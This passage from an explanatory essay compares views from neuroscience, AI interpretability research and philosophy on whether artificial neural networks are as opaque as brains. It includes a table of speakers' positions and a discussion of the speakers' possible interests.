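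The audience applauded a hostile question to Olah, and people posted jokes about the talk in the conference chat. The blogger, who thought Olah was right on the technical points, attributes this reaction to a split between the fields. Scientists who want to understand intelligent systems of any kind have mostly moved to AI, while those who want to understand animals and brains have stayed in neuroscience. Olah was offering the audience a system that was easier to study than the one they wanted to understand. Their reaction doesn't mean they thought language models were as hard to study as brains.

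Outside the research community, the policy essayist at Hyperdimensional combines the same two views. He describes a language model's computations as almost as intricate as biochemistry, but says that people have perfect information about them, which they don't have about living things. He compares networks with steam engines, which people built and used long before they understood the physics behind them. The example shows that people can come to understand a machine after building it, but it doesn't show that they will be able to summarise how networks work in a few laws, as they did with the physics of steam engines. He himself wrote in 2024 that networks might never be perfectly explainable in a way that satisfies human reason.

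### Philosophy

Much of the apparent disagreement among philosophers about whether neural networks and people are equally opaque arises because some write about mechanisms and others about reasons.

Chirimuuta, writing about mechanisms, describes a black box as something that turns inputs into outputs without any sign of how it does so. That could also describe a brain, but she compares networks with older formulas, not with brains. Like Amodei, she therefore asserts only the weak version's claim about networks.

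Crook and Kästner also accept that half, but their plan to study networks before testing animals depends on networks being easier to study. Cao and Yamins argue that some networks are good mechanistic models of the brain, but that is a separate issue from how opaque networks and brains are.

The philosophers whose conclusions most resemble the equal-opacity claim write about reasons. Zerilli and colleagues came close to the strong version in 2019 when they rejected the belief that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. Buckner's 2021 claim was weaker because it was about the kind of problem that people and networks share, not whether they have it to the same degree.

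The claim that artificial neural networks and brains are equally opaque is controversial even among the philosophers who discuss it most directly. Peters thinks that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, while Günther and Kasirzadeh think that engineers can often explain machines in a way that nobody can yet explain people. Hill assumes that the two are equally transparent, but only for the sake of argument.

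Buckner's conclusion is about people's accounts of themselves, not about cells and units, so an engineer could not use it to show that philosophers consider networks and brains equally hard to explain.

### The positions side by side

| Speaker | Field | Year | Version of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | Neuroscience | 2022 | Weak; equal ignorance of the algorithm, but networks are easier to observe |
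| Journalist at The Transmitter | Neuroscience reporting | 2024 | Strong, but only "often" |
| Author of *Trading places* in The Transmitter | Neuroscience | Undated | Weak, leaning towards in-principle |
| Author of *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* | Neuroscience | 2026 | Weak; rejects in-principle |
| Amodei | Computer science | 2025 | The half of the weak version about networks |
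| Olah | Computer science | 2026 | Rejects in-principle |
| Chirimuuta | Philosophy (mechanisms) | 2021 | The half of the weak version about networks |
| Crook and Kästner | Philosophy (mechanisms) | Undated | The same half; their plan assumes networks are easier to study |
| Buckner | Philosophy (reasons) | 2021 | Weak; same kind of problem, degree left open |
| Peters | Philosophy (reasons) | Undated | Rejects strong for some decisions |

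Most of the people in the table are known for work that connects networks with brains or AI with human decisions, so they aren't a representative sample of their fields, and the rows shouldn't be counted as votes. A neuroscientist who studies sleep in flies and never uses an artificial network is unlikely to appear in such a table. Journalists and conference organisers also choose people with something striking to say. The 1,366 people who attended Cosyne in 2026 may hold many opinions about language models, but the best record of the evening describes only one speaker and one listener.

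Some of the speakers also have an interest in how people see the problem. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, benefits if customers and investors believe that interpretability can succeed. Olah's company needs researchers, and he used his keynote to ask neuroscientists for help, which is easier if language models look like a more promising subject than brains. A company might also benefit from calling its models mysterious, if that makes them seem more powerful or makes their failures seem harder to prevent. Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain have a reason to resist the claim that the networks are opaque too.

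None of this makes the statements false. Anyone can check Olah's claim that researchers have all of a network's weights and can reset it, at least when the network is open. His opinion about how far this access will take researchers is harder to check, so his interests matter more there. But Hyperdimensional also quotes him suggesting that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". He had little to gain from saying so, which is a reason to take his doubts seriously.
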